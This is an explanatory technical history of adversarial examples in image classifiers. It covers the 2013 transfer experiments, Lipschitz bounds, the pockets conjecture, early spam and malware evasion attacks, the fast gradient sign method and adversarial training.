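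Random noise was far less damaging than adversarial perturbations. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training digits in either of the networks with two hidden layers, although it was larger than the adversarial perturbations for both. People can hardly read the digits when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly.

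Geometry explains much of this gap. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random perturbation is spread over 784 perpendicular directions, and typically only about 1/√784, or 1/28, of its length lies along any one of them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an L2 size of about 2.8, of which around 0.1 lies along the adversarial direction. The adversarial perturbations for the smaller network have an average L2 size of about 1.6, all of it along that direction.

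### Perturbations that fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one classifier and then tested them on the others. The table lists the share of training digits that each classifier got wrong. It omits the linear classifier with intermediate weight decay.

| Perturbations made for | Average size | Linear, weak decay | Linear, strong decay | 100 units per layer | 200 units per layer | Autoencoder |
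|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original digits) | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100 units per layer | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200 units per layer | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
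| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The perturbations clearly transfer in some cases. Those made for the network with 200 units per layer raised the error of the network with 100 from 0% to 20.3%. But some of the other figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. The strongly penalised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the digits with perturbations made for the smaller network, but it misclassified 21.2% with no perturbation at all. The perturbations that transferred best were made for that same linear classifier, and they were more than twice as large as most of the others.

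All six classifiers had learned from the same digits, so they might have shared errors that came from those particular images. To check this, the researchers split the 60,000 training digits in half. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half, and a third network, with the same shape as one of the first two, on the second half. They then made adversarial examples from the separate test digits.

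Perturbations made for the first network, with an average size of 0.062, caused the differently shaped network trained on the same half of the training data to misclassify 26.2% of the digits. The network trained on the other half misclassified only 5.9%. It misclassified 2.1% of the original test digits and 2.4% of those with random noise of about the same size, so the perturbations raised its error rate by 3.5 percentage points more than noise did.

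The researchers then kept the direction of each perturbation and enlarged it to a size of 0.1. (They call this a 40% increase, but from 0.06 it is about 67%.) The error rate rose to 98% in the network trained on the same half and to 43% in the third network, which was trained on the other half. Random noise of that size caused an error rate of 2.7%. Enlarged perturbations made for the third network caused error rates of 27% and 50% in the other two.

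These results are evidence that overfitting by individual models is not the whole explanation. An overfitted network has learned quirks of its training images or random starting weights. A second network trained on different images from different starting weights would have learned different quirks, so a perturbation made to exploit the first network's quirks should raise the second's error rate little more than random noise does. The second network's error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise, which means that both networks learned something in common from handwritten digits in general. Goodfellow and colleagues add that when different models misclassify the same adversarial example, they often agree on the wrong label, which would be odd if each model made its own erratic errors.

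The experiments do not rule out an effect of the particular training set, since two networks trained on the same digits shared far more errors than two trained on different digits, at both perturbation sizes. A minimal perturbation is also a severe test of transfer, because it moves the image only just across one network's decision boundary. If the second network's boundary is slightly further away in the same direction, that network's label will not change.

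In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured this gap for two neural networks trained on MNIST. In the adversarial direction, the average L2 distance was 1.64 from a test digit to the first network's border and 0.32 between the two networks' borders. Dividing 1.64 by 28 gives 0.059 per pixel, nearly the same as in 2013. On these averages, a perturbation about 20% larger than the minimum would cross both borders, which fits the sharp rise in errors when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their perturbations.

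Gu and Rigazio found another sign of shared structure. They trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits made for one network back into the originals, and it removed at least 90% of the errors on adversarial digits made for other networks. However, Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although each model was vulnerable to attacks made for it.

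Szegedy and colleagues inferred from the shared errors that adversarial examples might be useful for training. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. This brought the test error of a network with 100 units per layer below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of hidden layers, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. These error rates are for ordinary digits, so they do not show whether the network had become harder to fool.

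### How far a layer can stretch a perturbation

To explain how such a small change in an image could have such a large effect, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a perturbation. A layer φₖ has a Lipschitz constant of at most Lₖ if, for every input x and every change r,

||φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)|| ≤ Lₖ||r||

A Lipschitz constant of 4 means that the outputs for two inputs are never more than four times as far apart as the inputs. For a layer with weight matrix W, the upper bound on this constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. Adding the layer's biases does not change the distance between two outputs, and replacing negative values with zero cannot increase it. For convolutional layers, the researchers calculated the largest singular value from the Fourier transforms of the filters.

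When one layer feeds the next, their bounds multiply. The paper gives these values for AlexNet's eight layers:

| Layer | Upper bound | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
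| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

Even without AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, which have a separate bound, the product allows the class scores to move by nearly 800,000 times the size of the perturbation. A small bound would guarantee that no small perturbation could change the label. This one guarantees that the scores move by no more than 1 only for perturbations with an L2 size below about 0.0000013, which is some 3,000 times smaller than a change of one grey level in a single pixel.

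However, a large bound does not show that any adversarial example exists, as the paper notes. The network reaches the product of its layers' bounds only if the direction each layer stretches most becomes the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose that one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and that the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return positive inputs unchanged, so their true constant for such inputs is 1.

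*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that calculating a network's true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large networks in general. The paper's layer-by-layer bound for AlexNet is 36.2 million, which a more careful method reduces to an estimated 5.45 million. Both exceed the product of the 2013 figures, so the result evidently depends on the copy of the network and the details of the calculation. The simple product is still a standard result, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, derives it in the same way.

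A second weakness is that the constant has to hold for every possible input, including images that don't resemble anything, while adversarial examples concern what happens close to a real photograph. The Carnegie Mellon slides call the explanation "not very persuasive" for this reason. Researchers can also calculate bounds that hold only near a given image. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) reports such bounds for AlexNet and for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For small perturbations, these bounds were significantly lower than the layer-by-layer product.

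Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the bounds during training. Gu and Rigazio tried a local version of this, penalising each layer's sensitivity to its input at the training images. The average distortion needed to fool a network with 100 units per layer rose from 0.084 to 0.107, and its error on ordinary test digits rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. Reducing sensitivity therefore moved the border further away, as expected from the Lipschitz argument, but not nearly far enough to stop the search from finding adversarial examples for every digit. The bounds also don't explain transfer, as Szegedy and colleagues conceded in the 2013 paper, because two networks could both be very sensitive but to entirely different perturbations.

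### Adversarial examples as dense pockets

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how networks could do so well on test images if nearly every image has an adversarial example next to it. They suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that there is one near every test image. They also described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit, but said they did not have a deep understanding of how often these examples occur.

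*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turned the analogy into an actual classifier. The classifier labels real numbers as positive or negative, and is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier gets a perfect test score. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number, so an error is always nearby. The example shows that a perfect test score is compatible with having errors near every input, but, as Tanay and Griffin point out, it does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

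Taken literally, the analogy also conflicts with the paper's own Lipschitz bounds, which limit the change in a network's scores to a fixed multiple of the distance between two images. An image misclassified by a clear margin must therefore be surrounded by images with the same wrong label, and there can be no errors immediately around an image classified correctly by a clear margin. This means the errors fill regions with some volume and cannot be scattered among the correct answers like rational numbers among the reals. The conjecture can hold only in a looser form, in which the regions are small, numerous and hard to find by chance.

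Gu and Rigazio started from this looser version. They assumed that the pockets were small and that a little extra noise would push an adversarial example back out. With noise added to the input and all the hidden layers, their convolutional network recovered the correct label for more than 35% of adversarial digits. Blurring recovered more than half, but raised the error on ordinary digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. Neither method came close to restoring normal accuracy, and they concluded that the pockets were fairly large.

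Tabacof and Valle tested photographs as well as digits. They made 125 adversarial images for OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet, and added random noise to each one 100 times at every noise level. The images lost their wrong labels completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the perturbation that produced them. The original photographs withstood more noise. Adversarial images therefore occupy regions of some size, but their labels are less stable under noise than those of the original photographs. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a similar difference in stability and attributes it to narrow cones or sharply curved borders around adversarial examples.

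These regions also extend in many directions. For two fully connected MNIST networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations per digit that fooled the first network, about 25 of which also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these perturbations fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. The perturbations had an L2 size of 5, about three times the minimum, so the result applies well past the border. For two convolutional networks, they found 15 perpendicular perturbations, about two of which transferred. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a similar pattern for large photographs, with more than 50 such directions for 30% of the images tested on Inception v3, an ImageNet network.

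Even 44 directions are few compared with the 784 in an MNIST image, so it is no surprise that small random perturbations seldom work. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed that this takes no pockets at all. Suppose that the border near an image is flat, and that the network mislabels a share μ of noisy copies of the image, where the noise has standard deviation σ. The distance from the image to the border is then

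d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the border is 0.23 away. In an image of 3,072 pixel values, the size used in CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away. The nearest error is then more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies, although 99% of those copies get the right label.

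Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors they found for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the two were close for most images. In one example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph were labelled "miniature poodle". The flat-border formula predicted that the nearest error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. In a two-dimensional slice through the image space, this error lay in the same connected region as an error produced by the noise. At least in this case, the errors that random sampling seems never to find are part of a large region that stronger noise does reach.

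Tanay and Griffin also explain adversarial examples without pockets. In their account, natural images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. The border between two classes crosses the sheet in the right place, but it can tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet elsewhere. A small step off the sheet then changes the label, even though test images, which lie on the sheet, are well separated.

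The other half of the conjecture, that adversarial examples are improbable images, has had a more mixed reception. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes evidence on both sides. On MNIST, one group could detect targeted adversarial examples by their low probability under a model of the digits. Another group showed that adversarial examples can also occur where the probability of the data is high, so they need not be improbable. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of the field, listed low-probability pockets as the first of several hypotheses, none of them universally accepted.

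## How the discovery was made, and a second route from security research

Szegedy and colleagues explained how they searched for adversarial examples, but not how they found the first one. One obvious possibility is that it came from feature visualisation, which uses a very similar search. The most direct evidence comes from what two of the co-authors, Christian Szegedy and Ian Goodfellow, said about the discovery years later.

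### What Goodfellow and Szegedy remember

In his Stanford lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2017) described the discovery as a surprise. According to notes on the lecture, Szegedy had a network that classified images well and wanted to understand how it worked so that he could improve it. He took a picture of one object and used gradient ascent to try to turn it into a picture of another. The network's answer changed, but the picture looked the same. According to the notes, anyone who tried this would suspect a bug. Goodfellow (2016) gave a lecture with the same title at Berkeley, and one of its slides is headed "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'", which is consistent with this account.

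If the story is right, the first adversarial example was a failed visualisation. Someone who runs this search to learn about a network hopes to see the picture gain parts of the new object, such as an airplane's wings.

The account is indirect, because the notes report Goodfellow, who was describing someone else's experiment. He helped to write the 2013 paper, but there is no sign that he was present at the discovery. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a written version of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow says that his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2009 paper on activation maximisation. The email shows that one of the method's inventors knew of the result by 2012, but not that he or his method had prompted it.

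Szegedy described the discovery in an interview, highlights of which are on the website of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. He says that he discovered adversarial examples in 2011 and then set the work aside for almost two years. He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he was "too lazy" to write it. Then Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on intriguing properties of networks, with findings from several people. Some of them dropped out, and most of what remained was about adversarial examples.

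By Szegedy's account, the adversarial examples came first, and Zaremba's plan for a joint paper brought them together with the study of what units respond to. This weakens one argument for the link with visualisation, which is that the study of units might have led to the adversarial examples because the 2013 paper presents it first.

The date also narrows the possible influences. If Szegedy remembers the year correctly, he must have used a network other than AlexNet, the one behind the ostrich examples, which dates from 2012. Simonyan and colleagues did not publish their pictures of whole classes until December 2013. But the 2009 method was available, and Le and colleagues used it in 2011 on a network they had trained on YouTube frames. Szegedy and his co-authors later attacked that same network. He may well have known Le's work, but in the interview highlights he does not name the network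 or method he used, or say what he was trying to do.

### Co-authors, citations and later descriptions

The paper itself provides further evidence for the link. Its authors include Dumitru Erhan, the first author of the 2009 paper, and Rob Fergus, who developed the deconvolutional network with Zeiler (ICLR, 2024). It also cites earlier visualisation studies. This shows that the group knew the visualisation literature well in 2013, but Szegedy dates his discovery to two years earlier, before Zaremba had proposed the joint paper.

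Later researchers often describe the result as a product of activation maximisation. In *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) write that Szegedy and his co-authors discovered that the method can produce adversarial examples by starting from an image of one class and maximising the activation for another. This is a fair description of the computation, but it was made a decade later and adds no evidence about how the discovery was made.

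The objective in the 2013 paper gives Goodfellow's account some indirect support. The paper's search penalises the size of the perturbation, while the gradient ascent in Goodfellow's account does not. Researchers would have little reason to look for the *smallest* change that makes a classifier label a car as an ostrich until someone had noticed that a very small one is enough. Szegedy would have had that reason if he had already tried to transform an image and seen no change in it.

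Szegedy was fairly likely trying to understand a network when he found the effect. It is only a guess that he got the idea from Erhan and colleagues. Anyone who can train a network by backpropagation can also calculate its input gradient, and a computer security group arrived at a very similar search for different reasons.

### Spam that people can still read

Spammers change their messages to get past spam filters. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli trace the field to *Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, and to work by Lowd and Meek soon afterwards. Both groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could defeat a linear filter without making the message much harder to read.

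Such a filter adds up a weight for each word. For example, it might give "prize" a weight of +2 and "free" +1, subtract 1 from every total, and block any message that scores above 0. An email with both words scores 2, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda", at −1.2 each, the score falls to −0.4 and the email gets through, although it still offers a free prize. Spammers also misspelled words that would have raised the score.

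The altered spam message must stay readable, just as an altered photograph must look unchanged. In both cases a person gets the same content as before, but the classifier's output changes. The spam studies lacked a method for evading more complicated classifiers. According to Biggio and his co-authors, earlier work on evasion covered only linear classifiers and some others with a convenient geometry.

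### A gradient attack on malware detectors

Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented such a method in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, at a conference in Prague in September 2013. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues appeared late that year. Goodfellow calls the two discoveries concurrent and acknowledges that Biggio's group published first.

Their detector computes a number g(x) for each sample x, such as a PDF file, and classes the sample as malicious if g(x) is 0 or more. Starting from a malicious sample x₀, the attacker solves

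minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures how far the sample has changed and d_max is the most change the attacker can afford. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produced a wrong label. Biggio and colleagues instead fixed the amount of change and looked for the most confident error within it, because a designer can easily stop a sample that has only just crossed the border.

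Suppose a malicious sample has g = 1 and g falls by 2 for each unit of distance in the best direction. The border is then 0.5 away. A change of 0.55 brings g down to −0.1 and evades the detector. If the designer moves the threshold to −0.2, the detector catches that sample again, but an attacker who changes the original sample by 1.5 reaches g = −2 and still evades the detector.

The search uses gradient descent to lower g. If a step takes the sample more than d_max from the original, the computer moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The search stops when further steps bring almost no improvement. The computer rescales the gradient so that every step has the same length. Rescaling matters for a neural network whose output g lies between 0 and 1, because the gradient then contains the factor g(1 − g). That factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but about 0.01 when g is 0.99, so without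 rescaling the search would hardly move away from a sample that the network confidently classed as malicious.

The method works for any classifier whose output has a gradient. The paper derives the gradients for linear classifiers, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines (SVMs), which place the border to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. Biggio and colleagues credit Golland's "discriminative directions", an older technique for showing which differences between two groups of examples a classifier relies on. This route therefore also borrowed from a method for interpreting classifiers, although they do not cite feature visualisation as their inspiration.

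They also saw that the search could run into trouble far from any real data. Training puts few limits on g where there are no training samples. The search may stop there on a flat stretch where the detector still classes the sample as malicious, and even an apparent success is unreliable if the attacker is working from an estimate of g. They therefore added a term that rewards similarity to legitimate samples:

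minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The xᵢ are n samples that the attacker knows to be legitimate. The function k is largest when x coincides with xᵢ and decreases with distance, h sets how quickly it decreases, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. An image prior plays a similar part in feature visualisation. The term makes the attack more reliable, but the sample may now need more changes to reach the same value of g.

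For PDF files, the search is also limited to adding content, because removing content could break the malicious code. This restriction gave detectors little protection. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to get past a linear SVM. It also credits these attacks with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors were vulnerable, contrary to an earlier report.

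### Turning a 3 into a 7

Biggio and colleagues introduced their attack with handwritten digits because readers can see how the attack changes an image. *AdversariaLib* (2016), an article on software for such attacks, describes a version of this example. The researchers trained a linear SVM to tell 3s from 7s in the MNIST collection, then altered a 3 by gradient descent until the SVM classed it as a 7. The article shows the digit when its label changes and again after more steps.

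Because this SVM is linear, every step subtracts the same pattern from the digit. Apart from the effects of the limits on pixel values and any reward for resembling a real 7, the change to the 3 is a picture of the SVM's weights with the signs reversed.

The objective does not require the change to be imperceptible to people. The limit d_max stands for the attacker's effort or costs, and in spam filtering it might be the number of words a spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning. *AdversariaLib* presents both altered digits as successful evasions and does not claim that either would pass for the original. Malware authors don't need the altered file's contents to look like the original's, as long as the file still does its damage.

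Goodfellow's 2016 slides show the difference in a short timeline. It lists Biggio's group for fooling neural networks and Szegedy's for fooling ImageNet classifiers "imperceptibly", with Dalvi's paper on spam before both.

### The changing meaning of "adversarial example"

Goodfellow says that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper, and that he and his co-authors used it for images with small or imperceptible perturbations. Szegedy's working title had been about blind spots, which suggests a defect in the network rather than an attacker. The new name was closer to the language of security, although the paper was mainly about what networks learn.

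For a time Goodfellow used the term in the narrow sense. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for the website KDnuggets, he described adversarial examples as real examples with slight modifications and distinguished them from fooling images. By January 2017 he had changed his definition. The abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford defines them as inputs that someone has intentionally designed to make a model produce the wrong output, and adds only that they are often too subtle for people to notice.

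In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow defends this wider definition. Under it, the attacker may use any input, altered or not. For example, Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag to confuse a vision model, which tagged the photograph only as "material". Mistakes are judged against the correct answer rather than what people see, because people also fall for illusions. An input can also count as adversarial even if it fails to fool the model. If only successful attacks counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and researchers could not use it to compare defences.

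On this view, researchers limit the perturbation so that they still know the correct label without paying someone to check each image. A small distance is a poor guarantee of this if they choose the wrong measure. Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 in MNIST that were only 2.83 apart in L2 distance, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 by an L2 distance of 4.8 and left it a 4. The L∞ measure reverses the order, since no pixel in the noisy 4 changed by more than 0.3, while at least one pixel differed by 1 between the 4 and the 9.

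Who was first also depends on the definition. Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin with Szegedy and colleagues, and call the altered spam of 2004 the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They have a stake because they co-wrote the rival 2013 paper, but they are right if adversarial examples are defined by intent. Under the narrow definition, which covers only images that look unchanged to people, the spam does not qualify, and the digit example qualifies only if the change is hard to see. Goodfellow notes that the field has no agreed definition.

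### What each route contributed

Security researchers specified attacks in advance by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attack that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 already set a fixed limit on changes to the input and repeatedly corrected the input to stay within it, a method that later became standard for images. They also considered an attacker who cannot see inside the target classifier. This attacker collects similar data, uses the target to label it, trains a substitute classifier of the same type and optimises the attack against the substitute.

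Biggio and Roli credit the security work with first showing that attacks transfer, while Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues. The two sets of experiments tested different things. The security researchers trained a substitute to imitate the target, so it could be expected to share the target's weaknesses. The result from Szegedy and colleagues is more surprising because they found errors shared by networks that nobody had tried to make alike.

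They also showed how small a change could cause a mistake in a network that otherwise worked well. Designers of spam filters expected an intelligent opponent to get through sometimes. Goodfellow points out that mistakes in object recognition were so common until about 2013 that few people would have been interested in another way to cause them. Once networks classified most photographs correctly, a wrong label on an apparently unchanged photograph needed an explanation beyond an attacker's ingenuity.

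## The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, argued instead that the networks are too linear. Their argument led to an attack that needs only one gradient calculation per image, whereas the 2013 search needed a long optimisation.

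### How tiny changes add up

Take a linear score w·x with n weights, and a perturbation η that may change each pixel value by at most ε. The new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Each pixel value adds wᵢηᵢ to the change, which is at most ε|wᵢ|. An attacker gets this maximum from every pixel at once by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. This perturbation is ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

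ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays at ε however large the image is, but the total grows with n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.007, changing one value by ε moves the score by only 0.00007, but changing every value in the direction that raises the score moves it by about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.03. Matching the signs to the weights is therefore nearly 400 times as effective as choosing them at random, with changes of the same size. In an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, an attacker could move the score by at most 0.055 with the same ε and weights of the same size.

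A linear model responds to whatever pattern lines up with its weights, even if other patterns in the image are far stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture.

### One step for any network

A deep network has no single list of weights from pixels to score. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the input gradient of the training loss J instead:

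x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel by a fixed small amount in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the same per-pixel limit increases the loss more. For a deep network, the method gives the best perturbation only if the loss is close to linear over the size of the perturbation.

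For the two-pixel score from the first section, 2x₁ − x₂, with ε = 0.1, the method moves the image from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) and raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8. Ordinary gradient ascent would move the first pixel twice as far as the second. The sign method moves both by the full ε, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and a smaller change to either would raise the score less.

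In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method with ε = 0.007. The altered photograph looks the same to people, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the sign pattern alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

They also measured error rates on whole test sets. In a maxout network, which appears in two rows of the table, each unit returns the largest of several linear functions of its inputs.

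| Images | Classifier | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression (linear) | 0.25 | 99% | Not given |
| MNIST | Softmax (linear) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, so people can easily see it. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people still read the altered digits without difficulty. The MNIST results therefore show confident errors on readable digits, and the evidence that the method can work with changes people cannot see comes from the panda image. The CIFAR-10 value is not comparable with the MNIST one because it applies to rescaled pixels with a standard deviation of about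 0.5.

### A linear classifier for ImageNet

In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2015) showed the same effect without a deep network. He shrank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear classifier on them, with one weight per pixel value for each of 1,000 classes, or about 12.3 million weights. To make it label a photograph "goldfish", he added a small fraction of the goldfish weights to the pixels. As with any linear score, these weights are also the classifier's feature visualisation for "goldfish".

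He illustrates the arithmetic with ten input numbers, ranging from −4 to 5, and ten weights, each 1 or −1. The score starts at −3, which gives class 1 a probability of about 5%. Moving each input number by 0.5 in the direction of its weight adds 5 to the score and raises the probability to 88%. A change of 0.5 is large for numbers in that range, but with 1,000 inputs and weights of the same size, changes of 0.005 would also add 5.

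Karpathy's classifier ranked the right label first for only 3.0% of photographs, so it is less surprising that a small change could alter its answers. The experiment proves that a network can have this weakness without being deep, but not that deep networks fail for the same reason.

He also varied the strength of weight decay, a form of regularisation. With a strong penalty, the weights formed smooth pictures and he had to change photographs noticeably to fool the classifier, but its accuracy fell to 1.6%. With a very weak penalty, accuracy was 2.8%, and the classifier gave wrong labels with 100% confidence to altered photographs that looked identical to the originals. These classifiers were all linear and had the same number of inputs, so something besides linearity and image size determines how easy a classifier is to fool.

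### Is a deep network linear enough?

The full argument for deep networks has four steps:

- A change of at most ε per pixel can shift a linear score by ε times the sum of |w|.
- In a large image, this shift can exceed the correct class's lead even when ε is too small to see.
- Close to a photograph, a deep network's scores change almost linearly with the pixels.
- Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation made for one often fools another.

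Only the formula for the shift is a matter of pure algebra, while the other steps depend on what networks actually learn.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected networks to be nearly linear because designers build them that way to make them easier to train. A common activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, is linear on either side of zero. Even networks with S-shaped activation functions usually need careful tuning to keep most units on the nearly straight part of the curve.

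They checked this by moving a handwritten 4 along the sign direction and plotting the ten class scores against ε. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets. In *Adversarial Examples*, a lecture for a Berkeley course, Levine describes a later test that varied images in two directions at once, one adversarial and one random. The label changed at a fairly straight border along the adversarial direction and varied little along the random one.

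Linearity would also help explain fooling images, because a linear score keeps growing as an image moves away from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to classifiers trained on MNIST. The maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the images, and the linear softmax classifier did so for 59.8%. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step from noise towards a chosen class produced a fooling image 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes.

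Radial basis function (RBF) networks are a useful comparison because they are less linear. Each unit responds only to inputs close to a stored point. None of the noise images fooled such a network. Fast gradient sign perturbations with ε = 0.25 made it misclassify 55.4% of test digits, but its average confidence in the wrong labels was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. However, shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper ones well enough to solve this.

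The success of a single step is limited evidence for linearity, because the loss only has to keep rising along the chosen direction, and a curve can do that too. If the loss were linear, extra steps within the same limit would gain nothing, but Levine says that simple defences can defeat the fast method while more advanced attacks hold up better. Ordinary networks are therefore linear enough for one step to work, but not linear over the whole range of permitted changes.

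### Similar weights as an explanation of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues had found that networks share errors even when they are trained on different images. In the linear account, any perturbation that has a positive dot product with the loss gradient will cause an error if it is large enough, so a perturbation made for one network can also fool a second network with a roughly similar gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks have similar gradients because they all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights are much the same whichever sample of the data it learns from.

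They tested this by making adversarial digits for a maxout network and giving them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network was wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of this gap arose because the two classifiers made different numbers of mistakes. On digits that both the maxout network and the linear classifier got wrong, the two gave the same label 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the maxout and RBF networks was 54.3%.

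The agreement with the linear classifier is striking, since there are nine possible wrong labels. The RBF network's 54.3% is also well above chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to a linear component in its behaviour. They claim only that linearity explains a significant proportion of the shared errors. The result measures agreement between labels, not weights, so it is also compatible with any other reason for two models to rely on the same patterns in the training data.

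A further experiment counts against the idea that adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, which would average out across many networks. The researchers trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and combined their answers. The combination had an error rate of 91.1% on images perturbed to fool all twelve networks together, and 87.9% on images perturbed to fool just one of them.

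### Training on fast adversarial examples

The 2013 search was too slow to produce adversarial examples for large-scale training. With the fast method, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new ones at every training step, aimed at the network's current weights. They minimised the average of two losses:

½J(θ, x, y) + ½J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary images, and the second trains it to give the altered image the original label.

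Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 lowered a maxout network's error on ordinary MNIST test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%, but with it the error averaged 0.78% over five runs.

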